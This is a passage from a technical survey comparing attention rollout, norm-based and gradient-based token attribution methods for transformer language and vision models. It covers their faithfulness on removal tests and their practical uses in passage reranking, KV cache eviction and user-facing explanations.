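*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows this concentration in rollout maps for Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B. Nearly all the score fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's beginning-of-text marker, and the maps looked much the same for different texts. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA showed the same pattern, so it doesn't require a causal mask.

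When rollout was split by the number of attention steps in each path, one-step paths showed the weakest sinks and paths with more steps showed stronger ones. In a 28-layer model, standard rollout gives one-step paths only about a ten-millionth of its total weight, so the longer paths determine the result.

To measure how distinctive the maps were, they trained an image classifier on maps from four Llama and Gemma models to recognize which of 1,000 sentences a map came from, then tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B. Its accuracy was 27.9% for rollout, 52.6% for one-step paths and 76.5% for three-step paths. They had already removed the largest scores from every map, so the sinks' own scores can't account for the whole difference. But maps do well on this test if they differ between texts and agree between models, which they can do without showing what a prediction depends on.

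Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, also had little success with rollout on generative models. Their own method lowers one token's attention scores throughout the model and measures how much worse the model predicts the target text. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they tested how well methods locate the labeled answer to a question in a passage. ATMAN had an average precision of 73.7, against 72.7 for the gradient-based method by Chefer and colleagues and 51.7 for gradient times input. They report that rollout failed and leave it out of this comparison. They think it often emphasizes irrelevant tokens because its scores don't depend on the target. Sinks and the mask could equally be responsible, and their tests don't separate these causes.

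### Remedies and what they can hide

The simplest remedy is to drop the sink tokens and rescale the remaining scores. Dropping them after the matrix product makes a map easier to read, but it keeps the other tokens in the same order and so leaves the mask's bias toward early tokens in place. Removing sinks in every layer before multiplying has a larger effect, but it also hides that a head contributes little, as the first head does in this example.

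| | Sink | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Average of the heads, then drop the sink and rescale | – | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Drop the sink and rescale each head, then average | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rescaling each head separately makes the nearly inactive head count as much as the active one, and b loses its lead.

Users also have to decide what counts as a sink. Liang and colleagues set to zero any score more than three standard deviations above its row's mean. This rule can delete the one word that matters. It also can't remove anything from a row of fewer than 11 scores, because no score in a row that short can be that far above the mean. If a row has two equally strong sinks, it needs at least 21 scores before the rule can remove either. Always dropping the first token is more predictable, but in a text without a beginning marker that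 token is an ordinary word, such as "Not" in "Not worth seeing".

Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value vector is short in Llama-3.1-8B, so weighting attention by value norms lowers that token's score without a cut-off and without inflating inactive heads. But norm-based scores don't show how much a sink reduces the contributions of other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero and 0.1 to a token whose value is 10. The sink's score is 0 and the head's output is 1, but without the sink the other token would get all the attention and the output would be 10.

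Norms don't correct for the mask either. For the Qwen models and SmolLM3, Herasimchyk and colleagues used matrices that included the value vectors and output projections, but the results with standard rollout's residual weight were still at a distance of 0.57 to 0.60 from measured influence.

Correcting for position is meant to deal with the mask, but the result depends on how one reads Abnar and Zuidema's advice. One reading is to divide each token's score by the number of positions that can attend to it. In the three-token example, this gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.106, 0.118 and 0.444 after two layers, so token 2 now ranks above token 1. After 12 layers the scores are 0.315, 0.024 and 0.008, and token 1 is far ahead again. Dividing instead by the score each token would get under completely even attention works at any depth, because all three tokens then score exactly 1. However,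 token 3's score under even attention is only 0.008 after 12 layers, so overestimating its uncorrected score by 0.008 would double its corrected score.

Both versions can also hide real influence. The gradient profiles were high at the start and end of the text, so early tokens do affect these models' predictions more than tokens in the middle. A corrected ranking shows which tokens score higher than expected for their position, which may not be the tokens that matter most.

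Gated attention removes most of the sinks from the model. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each entry of every head's output by a factor computed from the current position's vector. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this cut the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Gating has to be part of training, so it doesn't help explain an existing standard model.

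Gating also changes how much each head contributes in a way that attention maps don't show. The average gate factor was 0.116, so the gates removed most of what the heads produced. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its weight to token a and has a gate factor of 0.05, while another gives 0.6 to token b and has a factor of 0.8. Averaging the attention weights ranks a above b, but after gating, a's weight is 0.045 and b's is 0.48. Norm-based scores can include the gate, because the output is still a sum over tokens once the factors are known. Rollout would need the factors as extra head weights, and the causal mask would still favor early tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls it an open problem to find practical solutions to the information-flow problems that the mask creates.

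## Do the rankings agree with what the model does when a token is removed?

Attention rollout's rankings on BERT mostly disagree with what the model does when a token is removed. Norm-based rankings usually do better on removal tests, and methods that also use the direction of the vectors do better still. But the order of the methods changes with the task, the model and the test. GlobEnc's scores correlate at 0.77 with gradient scores in one study and at about zero with blank-out scores in another.

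### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

Ferrando and colleagues compared rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the model loses without the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it loses with only those tokens, so lower is better. The comparison used BERT on short texts (SST-2 and verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences) and on longer reviews from IMDb and Yelp. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

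| Method | SST-2 | Verb agreement | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 |
| Gradient length | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.284 / 0.145 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 |
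| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.372 / 0.088 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 |

Rollout ranks last on both measures in every case. On SST-2, a model given only rollout's top tokens loses 0.27 of its confidence on average, compared with 0.04 for ALTI's. The same methods rank first and last on SST-2 when the model is RoBERTa or DistilBERT. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell whether rollout's score of 0.074 is better than chance.

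The order of norms and gradients depends on the dataset. GlobEnc has lower comprehensiveness than gradient length on the short texts but higher on the reviews. Ferrando and colleagues also observed that gradient methods became less accurate as texts got longer. ALTI's lead is largest on Yelp, where it scores more than twice as high as any other method in the table. (A second table in the same paper gives it 0.221 there, which would still put it first.)

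### Value Zeroing

Taking a token out of the text also changes the attention weights of the others. Value Zeroing, the method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, blocks only what the token passes on. To score token $j$ for position $i$ in one layer, it

1. computes the layer as usual and keeps the attention weights,
2. replaces token $j$'s value vector with zeros in every head,
3. recomputes the output at position $i$, including the residual connection, both normalizations and the feed-forward network, and
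4. measures how far the output vector has turned.

With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for the output without token $j$'s value, the score is the cosine distance

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big).$$

Unlike a norm, this score measures what remains of a token's effect at the end of the layer, so a contribution that the feed-forward network suppresses gets a low score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls the method computationally heavy because each layer has to run again for every token.

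The first test used grammatical sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" determines the right verb. The researchers took 4,276 such sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, and used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after it, so it must have used the decisive word. For each layer, they then measured how much of each method's score went to that word and how highly the method ranked it.

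Value Zeroing highlighted the decisive word more than the other methods that score mixing. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, which can happen when special tokens receive much of the attention. In a sentence of 8 tokens, random scores give the decisive word 0.125 on average. If half the attention goes to the classification and separator tokens and the other six tokens share the rest equally, each of them, including the decisive word, gets only 0.083. Multiplying the weights by norms improved the results a lot, as we would expect if large weights fall on short vectors.

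For the second test, the researchers used rollout's matrix product to combine each method's scores across layers, then correlated the combined scores with blank-out scores. The row for attention weights is therefore also a rollout.

| Score | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
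| Same, plus first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The highest possible correlation may not be much above 0.31, so that value is not necessarily poor. In one of the test sentences, blanking out "pictures" lowered the model's confidence by 0.99, so the other tokens could hardly matter. Their order is then mostly noise, but it still affects the Spearman correlation. If one of $n$ tokens matters and the rest are in random order, a method that always ranks that token first and the others at random has an expected correlation of $3/(n+1)$, or 0.33 for 8 tokens. The values near zero are still bad, because ranking just the most important token correctly would have raised them.

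### Why GlobEnc scores 0.77 in one study and −0.09 in another

Modarressi and colleagues found the correlation of 0.77 on SST-2. Both studies used BERT-base and the same matrix product, but little else was the same. Modarressi and colleagues used a model that classified film reviews, ranked tokens for the classification token, and compared the ranking with gradient-times-input scores. The other study used a model that filled in a missing word, ranked tokens for the masked position, and compared the ranking with blank-out scores.

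Ferrando and colleagues tested GlobEnc on both kinds of task, which helps to separate these causes. On SST-2, GlobEnc's comprehensiveness was 0.174. Ranking tokens by the length of gradient times input, the reference that GlobEnc matched so well, gave 0.199, and ALTI reached 0.317. So GlobEnc's high correlation with the reference appears to be real, but the reference itself is mediocre at finding the tokens whose removal matters.

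The task alone can't explain the rank correlation of −0.09 either. On verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences, GlobEnc's comprehensiveness was 0.251, more than twice rollout's 0.108. Comprehensiveness depends only on the tokens near the top of the list, while a rank correlation depends on the whole list.

Very short sentences may account for some of the rest. Including the residual connection raised the correlation of norms with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73 on SST-2 but lowered their correlation with blank-out scores from 0.14 to −0.05 on BLiMP. The residual connection pushes the output position's own token toward the top of the ranking, and a misplaced token lowers the correlation more in a short list. In a list of 8 tokens, one misplaced token can reduce a perfect correlation to 0.33.

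Value Zeroing doesn't succeed on every task either. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) used rollout to combine its scores across layers on SST-2 and concluded that the ranking was not faithful. They suspect the problem comes from rollout's matrix product and from zeroing one token at a time, which can miss words that make each other redundant, such as "mediocre" and "bad" in the same sentence.

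### What each yardstick misses

Gradients are the least reliable reference for newer models. When Jantsch and colleagues tested rankings on Llama-3.1-8B, the plain gradient scored −3.27 on the reading-comprehension questions, compared with 1.75 for a random ranking and 61.61 for integrated gradients. A new method that agreed perfectly with the plain gradient on this task would therefore also score below random. Abbasi and colleagues found that even integrated gradients did worse than chance with Llama 2 on SST-2.

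Gradients can also look wrong because they measure something other than mixing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* measured how easily a classifier could read "singular" or "plural" from the masked position in each layer. This got easier with depth, while the gradient score of the word that determines the answer fell. For gradient times input in pretrained BERT, the correlation between the two was about −0.96. The paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for analyzing single layers. But once the masked position has taken in whether that word is singular or plural, the prediction no longer depends on the vector at the word's own position. A falling gradient would then correctly measure what the prediction still depends on, though not mixing.

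Another weakness of deletion is that it creates unusual inputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on whether one masks or replaces tokens, and that methods should be compared using identical changes to the input. This makes results hard to compare across papers, and sometimes within one. For example, Abbasi and colleagues masked tokens for BERT but deleted them for Llama 2, which has no mask token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* adds that the scale and density of the attribution scores can affect the evaluation.

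In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (September 2026), Cui and Fan object to removal tests in principle. They argue that a child would not exist without the father, so a removal test would give him all the credit. The mother would also get all the credit, and the two shares would add up to 200%. This is a good objection to using removal to divide credit, but it is much weaker when the question is whether the output would change without a certain word, because removing the word tests this directly.

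A more practical check is whether two kinds of intervention agree. Jantsch and colleagues applied their method to the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and compared its scores with those from activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on an altered text. The two methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them did almost nothing and their order was noise. The short grammar sentences had the same problem, which is a reason to prefer measures of agreement at the top of a ranking.

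Human judgments are a poor reference when several words each give the answer, because people can mark all of those words but can't know which one a model uses. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used biographies in which two to six words each reveal a person's gender. In a text about an American actor, for example, his name, the word "actor" and an earlier "He" all point to "his" as the missing pronoun. According to Value Zeroing, BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Norms showed the same pattern, while attention weights and rollout showed no clear pattern in either model.

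They confirmed this with value patching. For each cue, they replaced its value vector in one layer with the vector from a copy of the text with all the genders reversed, and measured how much less likely the correct pronoun became. The attention weights stay fixed and the new vector is one the model could normally produce, so this test avoids much of the doubt about deletion. However, it requires a suitable opposite for every cue, which few tasks offer.

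### One map for every class

All these tests measure the probability of a particular output, but rollout gives the same map for every output. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated images, also notes this limitation. Chefer and colleagues similarly criticize many methods for image models for returning one map even when the image contains several objects.

Suppose a classifier reads "dull plot, superb acting". Its score for "positive" is the sum of the words' contributions, and its score for "negative" is the same sum with the opposite sign.

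| | dull | superb |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout score | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to "positive" | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Contribution to "negative" | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The model predicts "positive", but rollout ranks "dull" first. Removing "dull" makes the model more confident, so the top-ranked word has negative comprehensiveness. The same ranking would be right as an explanation of which words support "negative". Value Zeroing, ALTI and GlobEnc also stop before the classifier, so their rankings don't show which class a token supports either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* still uses rollout because rollout's map directly shows how the model routes information.

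### Weighting rollout by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, made rollout depend on the class by weighting the attention maps with gradients. For a chosen class score $g$, let $\nabla A^{l,h}$ hold the change in $g$ for a small change in each attention weight. Each layer's matrix is then

$$\hat{A}^{l} = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A^{l,h} \odot A^{l,h}\big)^{+}, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L} \cdots \hat{A}^{1},$$

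where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes how the method also covers models in which text attends to an image, or a decoder to an encoder. An earlier version by Chefer and colleagues combined the gradients with relevance scores from LRP.

This has more in common with norm-based analysis than the formula suggests. The attention output is $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, so for one head

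$$\alpha_{i,j}\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \cdot \nabla_{y_i} g.$$

This method scores a token by how far the vector $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ points in the direction that raises the class score, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measure the same vector's length. An attention sink with a short transformed vector therefore tends to get a low score without special treatment. However, the method has the weaknesses of gradients, and it discards all evidence against the class.

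Cui and Fan found a problem in the matrix product. For three layers, with $W_l$ for the gradient-weighted part of $\hat{A}^l$, it expands to

$$I + (W_1 + W_2 + W_3) + (W_2 W_1 + W_3 W_1 + W_3 W_2) + W_3 W_2 W_1.$$

In ordinary rollout, the entries are shares, and a share of a share is still a share. But an entry of $W_l$ is an amount of the output. If the model predicts a length in meters, the single terms are in meters, the products of two are in square meters, and the product of three is in cubic meters, so it makes no sense to add them.

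Changing the unit of the prediction can change a ranking. Suppose a model predicts in meters, and patch a gets 0.02 from the single terms and 0.0001 from the products of two, while patch b gets 0.01 and 0.0004. Patch a ranks first, with 0.0201 against 0.0104. If the model gave the same prediction in centimeters, the single terms would grow by a factor of 100 and the products by a factor of 10,000. Patch b would then rank first, with 1 + 4 = 5 against 2 + 1 = 3.

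The products are usually too small to matter in practice. Cui and Fan computed 2.3 billion weighted attention values for the image classifier ViT-Base on 5,000 images. The mean was 0.00002, and only 1,066 values reached 0.1. When they removed patches in order of score, the full method and a plain sum of the single terms gave nearly identical results. For the object detector DETR, 1,025 of 26.5 billion values were 1 or larger, so the products might matter more there.

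So the products probably don't make this method's published maps wrong, but the maps aren't really rollouts either. The output position's row is left with the weighted attention that this position gives directly to each patch, summed over the layers. If a patch's information moves to a neighbor before reaching the output position, the score goes to the neighbor, which is the problem rollout was meant to solve. Cui and Fan's replacement sums integrated-gradients scores for each position at every layer, but those positions also hold mixed information.

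*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) does not use the matrix product. For each word that a vision-language model generates, it takes the gradients of the word's score with respect to the attention from the current position to the image. It sums these gradients over layers and heads, giving more weight to heads that respond more strongly to the image than to the text.

### Reading each token with the classifier

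NormXLogit gets class-specific scores without gradients or a product across layers. Abbasi and colleagues apply the model's classifier, which normally reads only the classification token (or the last token in Llama 2), to the final vector of every token. They multiply its score for class $k$, written $c_k$, by the length of the token's input embedding:

$$s_i = \|x_i^0\| \cdot c_k(x_i^L)$$

The comparison includes embedding length because rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings. The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a larger number means a better ranking.

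| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | Llama 2 (7B), SST-2 | Llama 2 (7B), MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.256 | 0.421 |
| Gradient length | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.216 | 0.419 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.220 | 0.448 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | – | – |
| Embedding length alone | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.299 | 0.420 |
| Classifier score alone | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.518 |
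| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.341 | 0.519 |

On BERT, DecompX remains clearly better on SST-2 and slightly better on MNLI. On Llama 2, where Abbasi and colleagues could not apply DecompX, NormXLogit beats the gradient methods, but nearly all of its success comes from the classifier. Embedding length alone also beats the gradient methods on SST-2, even though a word's embedding has the same length in every text and for every class.

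Reading the final vectors this way assumes that each one still mainly represents its own token. Abbasi and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the low mixing ratios in BERT, but when Brunner and colleagues measured contributions with gradients, a token's own share was only about a tenth by the last layer. In a left-to-right model, a neutral word after "a superb" could score high for "positive" because its vector carries information from "superb". The removal results suggest that this mixing doesn't ruin the ranking, though it could mislead someone who looks at individual words.

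Abbasi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on BLiMP sentences and scored each token's vector for the word "plural", which the model never had to predict. These scores picked out the decisive word better than all the other methods they tested. High agreement with the word that people consider decisive can therefore mean that a method finds where the model stores grammatical number, not what it used to make its prediction.

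### Larger decoder models

The 2026 results for rollout on large decoder models are mixed. Jantsch and colleagues tested it on factual statements with Llama-3.1-8B, and overall it did worse than a random ranking. Removing rollout's top tokens lowered the answer's probability slightly more than removing random ones (an area under the probability curve of 13.26 against 14.22, where lower is better). But keeping only its top tokens preserved less of that probability than keeping random ones (15.72 against 22.78, where higher is better). They excluded special tokens from this test, so the beginning-of-text marker can't have taken up a place in the ranking. They report the same order of methods for five other models, including Qwen2.5-32B.

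*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests rollout on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads an image and a question and writes out its reasoning before answering. The deletion test removes tokens in order of rank and measures how likely the original response remains, so a lower score is better. The insertion test restores the tokens in the same order, so a higher score is better. The table shows the results averaged over six sets of visual questions.

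| Method | Image patches, insertion | Image patches, deletion | Patches and text, insertion | Patches and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Attention rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

When only image patches are ranked, rollout matches AttnLRP on insertion and is somewhat worse on deletion. When text is also ranked, rollout does worse than AttnLRP on both. The difference may arise because patches in the first setting are ranked only against each other, so a text token that acts as a sink can't outrank them. ReAGent, which replaces tokens and measures how the prediction changes, comes last, even though Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that removal tests favor methods that alter the input themselves.

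Like the score by Cunningham and Cirone, Yuan and colleagues' VTRACE measures how far each token's transformed vector points along the attention output, after subtracting the average vector of all image or all text tokens. It then adds up the paths from the input to the response that pass through the model's written reasoning. Without these paths, its insertion score for patches and text falls from 0.61 to 0.47, below rollout's. Better measurement within each layer therefore can't be the main reason for its lead.

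In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) agree that averaging attention over heads is unreliable. They removed tokens from example texts and used the effects to learn how much each head's attention should count, rather than adding norms or gradients. The resulting method, AT2, performed on par with methods that need many removals for every new text, and it used much less computation. When they used AT2 to cut the less important parts of the context in a question-answering task, the answers improved.

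## When is a simple attention ranking enough for a first pass?

A simple attention ranking is enough when a mistake would do little harm or a later step can catch it. Simple rankings here are those based on attention weights, rollout, or weights multiplied by value norms, all of which need only one run of the model. The table compares four common uses.

| Use | What a mistake costs | Is a cheap ranking enough? |
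|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens to test next | A wasted test, or a token that nobody tests | Usually, if the shortlist is generous |
| Shortlisting passages | A relevant passage drops out | Often, after correcting for bias |
| Discarding cached tokens | The model loses information for the rest of its response | Only with safeguards and tests on the actual task |
| Telling a user why a model answered as it did | The user acts on a false reason | No, except to choose what to test |

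### What a cheap ranking saves

In the GlobEnc timings by Modarressi and colleagues, all the attention and norm maps took 5 seconds for 256 sentences, while gradient maps between hidden vectors took 2 hours.

Most users would save less compute than this comparison suggests, because those gradient maps cover all pairs of positions in every layer. Gradient scores for a single prediction need only one backward pass. Timings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B imply that a backward pass takes roughly four times as long as a forward pass. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to prefer attention to a plain gradient, although the gradient may rank tokens badly for other reasons.

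A simple attention ranking saves much more computation when the alternative is removal tests, which need one forward pass per token. Testing every token in a 2,000-token text takes 2,001 passes, including one for the unchanged text, while testing a shortlist of 20 takes 21.

Getting attention weights can also require extra computation. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* points out that fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full matrix. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one head's matrix has about a billion entries. If only the attention from the last few tokens is needed, those rows can be recomputed with little work. Rollout can't use this shortcut, because it also needs the rows for other positions in the lower layers. Value norms need little extra memory. They add one number per value vector, or 1/256 of the key-value cache in a model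 whose heads use vectors of 128 numbers.

### Choosing what to test next

A shortlist for further tests can include some unimportant tokens, because each one adds only one test. Leaving out an important token is the greater danger. The ranking should therefore be judged by how many of the important tokens reach the top, rather than by whether the whole list is in the right order.

Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with GradientExplainer, which approximates SHAP scores, in age-prediction models that use 72 variables. Depending on the number of layers, the two methods shared on average 50% to 78% of their top six variables (about three to five). Two random lists of six would share half a variable on average. A ranking that used only variation in the data, not the model, shared about two of its top six with GradientExplainer.

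Over all 72 variables, however, the rank correlation between rollout and GradientExplainer was close to zero. The two results are compatible because six variables have little influence on a correlation over 72. Even if both methods picked the same top six and ordered the rest at random, the expected correlation would be only 0.23. So the top of a rollout ranking can be useful even when the rest is close to noise.

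This evidence comes from only one group of patients and three training runs at each depth, and the SHAP scores are approximations, not ground truth about the model. Rollout rankings also varied somewhat between training runs with different random starts (a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80), and more than the GradientExplainer rankings did. A sensible shortlist would therefore include more tokens than one expects to matter, plus a few chosen at random.

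For large decoder models, averaged attention looks like a better starting point than rollout. In removal tests by Jantsch and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged attention clearly beat a random ranking on all three datasets, while rollout did worse than random on one. But averaged attention isn't reliable for every model, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it performed quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

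### Shortlisting passages

A search engine often retrieves a hundred passages, and a language model then puts the most relevant ones first. The usual approach is to have the model write out a ranking. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, read the ranking from attention instead. They place the passages before the query $Q$ and add up the attention that each passage token $j$ receives from the query tokens, over all layers and heads:

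$$a_j(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \sum_{k \in Q} \alpha_{k,j}^{l,h}, \qquad \text{score}(D) = \sum_{j \in D} \big(a_j(Q) - a_j(\text{N/A})\big)$$

The second term repeats the calculation with "N/A" as the query. A passage can't be relevant to an empty query, so any attention it receives must come from the model's biases. This test showed that Llama-3.1-8B favors passages at the beginning and end of the input, along with titles, names and punctuation. Subtracting this term should also reduce any advantage long passages get from having more tokens to sum. The full method leaves out a few tokens with unusually negative scores.

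With Llama-3.1-8B, this method raised the average nDCG@10 score on 11 search datasets from 40.1 for the original keyword search to 49.1. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten. The same model scored 48.6 when it wrote out a ranking. Reading attention takes only two forward passes and cut the waiting time by more than 60% compared with writing out a ranking.

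The next table shows that these good results depend on more than raw attention. The second column gives the average nDCG@10 over two datasets. The third gives the average share of relevant passages in the top five, for questions that need several passages.

| Version | One passage needed | Several passages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| Without subtracting the "N/A" scores | 50.0 | 58.2 |
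| Attention from the last query token only | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Last query token only, without subtraction | 40.5 | 45.7 |

The method also did worse than a written ranking on DBPedia-Entity (35.3 against 41.4), where many irrelevant passages share words with the query. Keeping extra passages would protect against some of these errors.

Newer methods don't weight all heads equally. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) uses heads whose attention from the query predicted relevance on a small labeled set. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) picks heads that attend to relevant documents and not to irrelevant ones. It reports better results than earlier methods, but warns that prompt wording matters for tasks other than question answering, such as finding duplicates or counter-evidence. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues that any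 fixed set of heads can be a poor choice because the useful heads differ from query to query. *HeadRank* (2026) also ranks passages with attention heads and generates no text.

Finding passages relevant to a query is the best-supported use of a simple attention ranking, partly because it requires less of attention than explaining the model's answer does. The tests measure whether a passage is relevant to the query, which people can label in advance, but not whether the model relied on that passage for its answer.

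### Discarding cached tokens

When a language model deletes cached tokens to save memory, only the highest-scoring ones remain available for later steps (*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, 2026). According to *BeaconKV* (2026), many methods compute these scores from the attention of a few recent tokens, on the assumption that the next tokens will need similar information.

Deleting the wrong token can harm later answers, because the model can't recover it when a question depends on it. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) deleted 60% of the cache to test how much damage this does and whether value norms help. The first three columns give the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the last measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

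| Cache | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | Gemma 7B, arXiv summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72 | 65 | 55 | 39.09 |
| Attention only | 47 | 54 | 12 | 26.75 |
| Attention times value norm | 46 | 58 | 13 | 26.84 |
| Different budget for each layer | 67 | 60 | 18 | 29.75 |

Value norms made almost no difference except on Qasper, which has only 100 test questions. Giving more of the cache to sensitive layers helped Llama far more on HotpotQA. Gemma lost most of its correct answers with every method, so a ranking that is tolerable for one model can be useless for another.

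Earlier evidence was more favorable to value norms. In *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplying attention by the value norm beat attention alone on 12 to 14 of 16 tasks, depending on the model and the attention score. But that experiment kept half the cache and used other models, and many of the gains were small. Researchers continue to use value vectors. *AhaKV* (2025) smooths the norms over neighboring tokens because they vary irregularly. *SelKV* (2026) combines attention with value vectors, selects tokens separately for each head, and keeps any token selected for at least one head, as far as the budget allows.

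A ranking used to delete tokens from the KV cache should keep attention sinks, even though an explanation would discount them. A norm-based score would delete them because their value vectors are short, but their large attention weights would then shift to the other tokens, which can make the model much worse. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that deletion methods keep a few sinks and the most recent tokens regardless of score. It also warns that scores from different heads aren't comparable, and that nearly equal scores are useless because the cut-off then falls almost at random. In one test with Qwen3-0.6B, a trained scorer that produced nearly equal scores reached 4.33 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 70.01 for the full cache.

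### Telling a user why

Readers usually can't tell when an explanation is wrong. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested how far rollout can be trusted in this situation. Its main dataset contains about 173,000 labeled maps of silicon wafers in nine classes, eight for kinds of defect pattern and one for no defect. The researchers trained a small 12-layer vision transformer three times and explained its predictions with rollout. They then set the highest-ranked pixels to zero step by step and recorded the average probability of the predicted class. A lower average means the ranking found pixels the model needed.

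They repeated the test on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs with and without defects, using a transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. RISE, the reference method, hides random parts of an image 4,000 times and gives high scores to the parts that were visible when the model's confidence was high.

| Ranking of pixels | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 | not reported |
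| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

(The wafer score for last-layer attention is an average over three training runs. The other wafer scores come from one run, and rollout's average over three runs was 0.211.)

On the wafers, rollout did much better than a random order and than last-layer attention alone, so it did find pixels that mattered. RISE did better than rollout on both datasets, but it needed 4,000 forward passes instead of one. The audit also compared rollout with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on three other classifiers. In that comparison, rollout scored best on the wafers and worst on the product photographs, but these results are harder to interpret because each method explained a different model.

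The wafer result also depended on how the researchers removed pixels. Replacing them with a blur of their surroundings raised rollout's score from 0.221 to 0.693 (lower is better). That was worse than Grad-CAM's scores on two of the other models (0.559 and 0.681) and only slightly better than its score on the third (0.700). Setting pixels to zero makes sense for wafers because zero means background, and blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the model to recognize. Still, a user would need to know which test supports the explanation.

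On the product photographs, rollout's maps overlapped with the real defects more than Grad-CAM's (0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141, where 1 is perfect overlap), but rollout had the worst deletion score. An inspector could easily trust these maps because they highlight the defect, although the model's decision depended more on other pixels. The audit recommends a fast method such as rollout for quick visual review and RISE for checking faithfulness offline.

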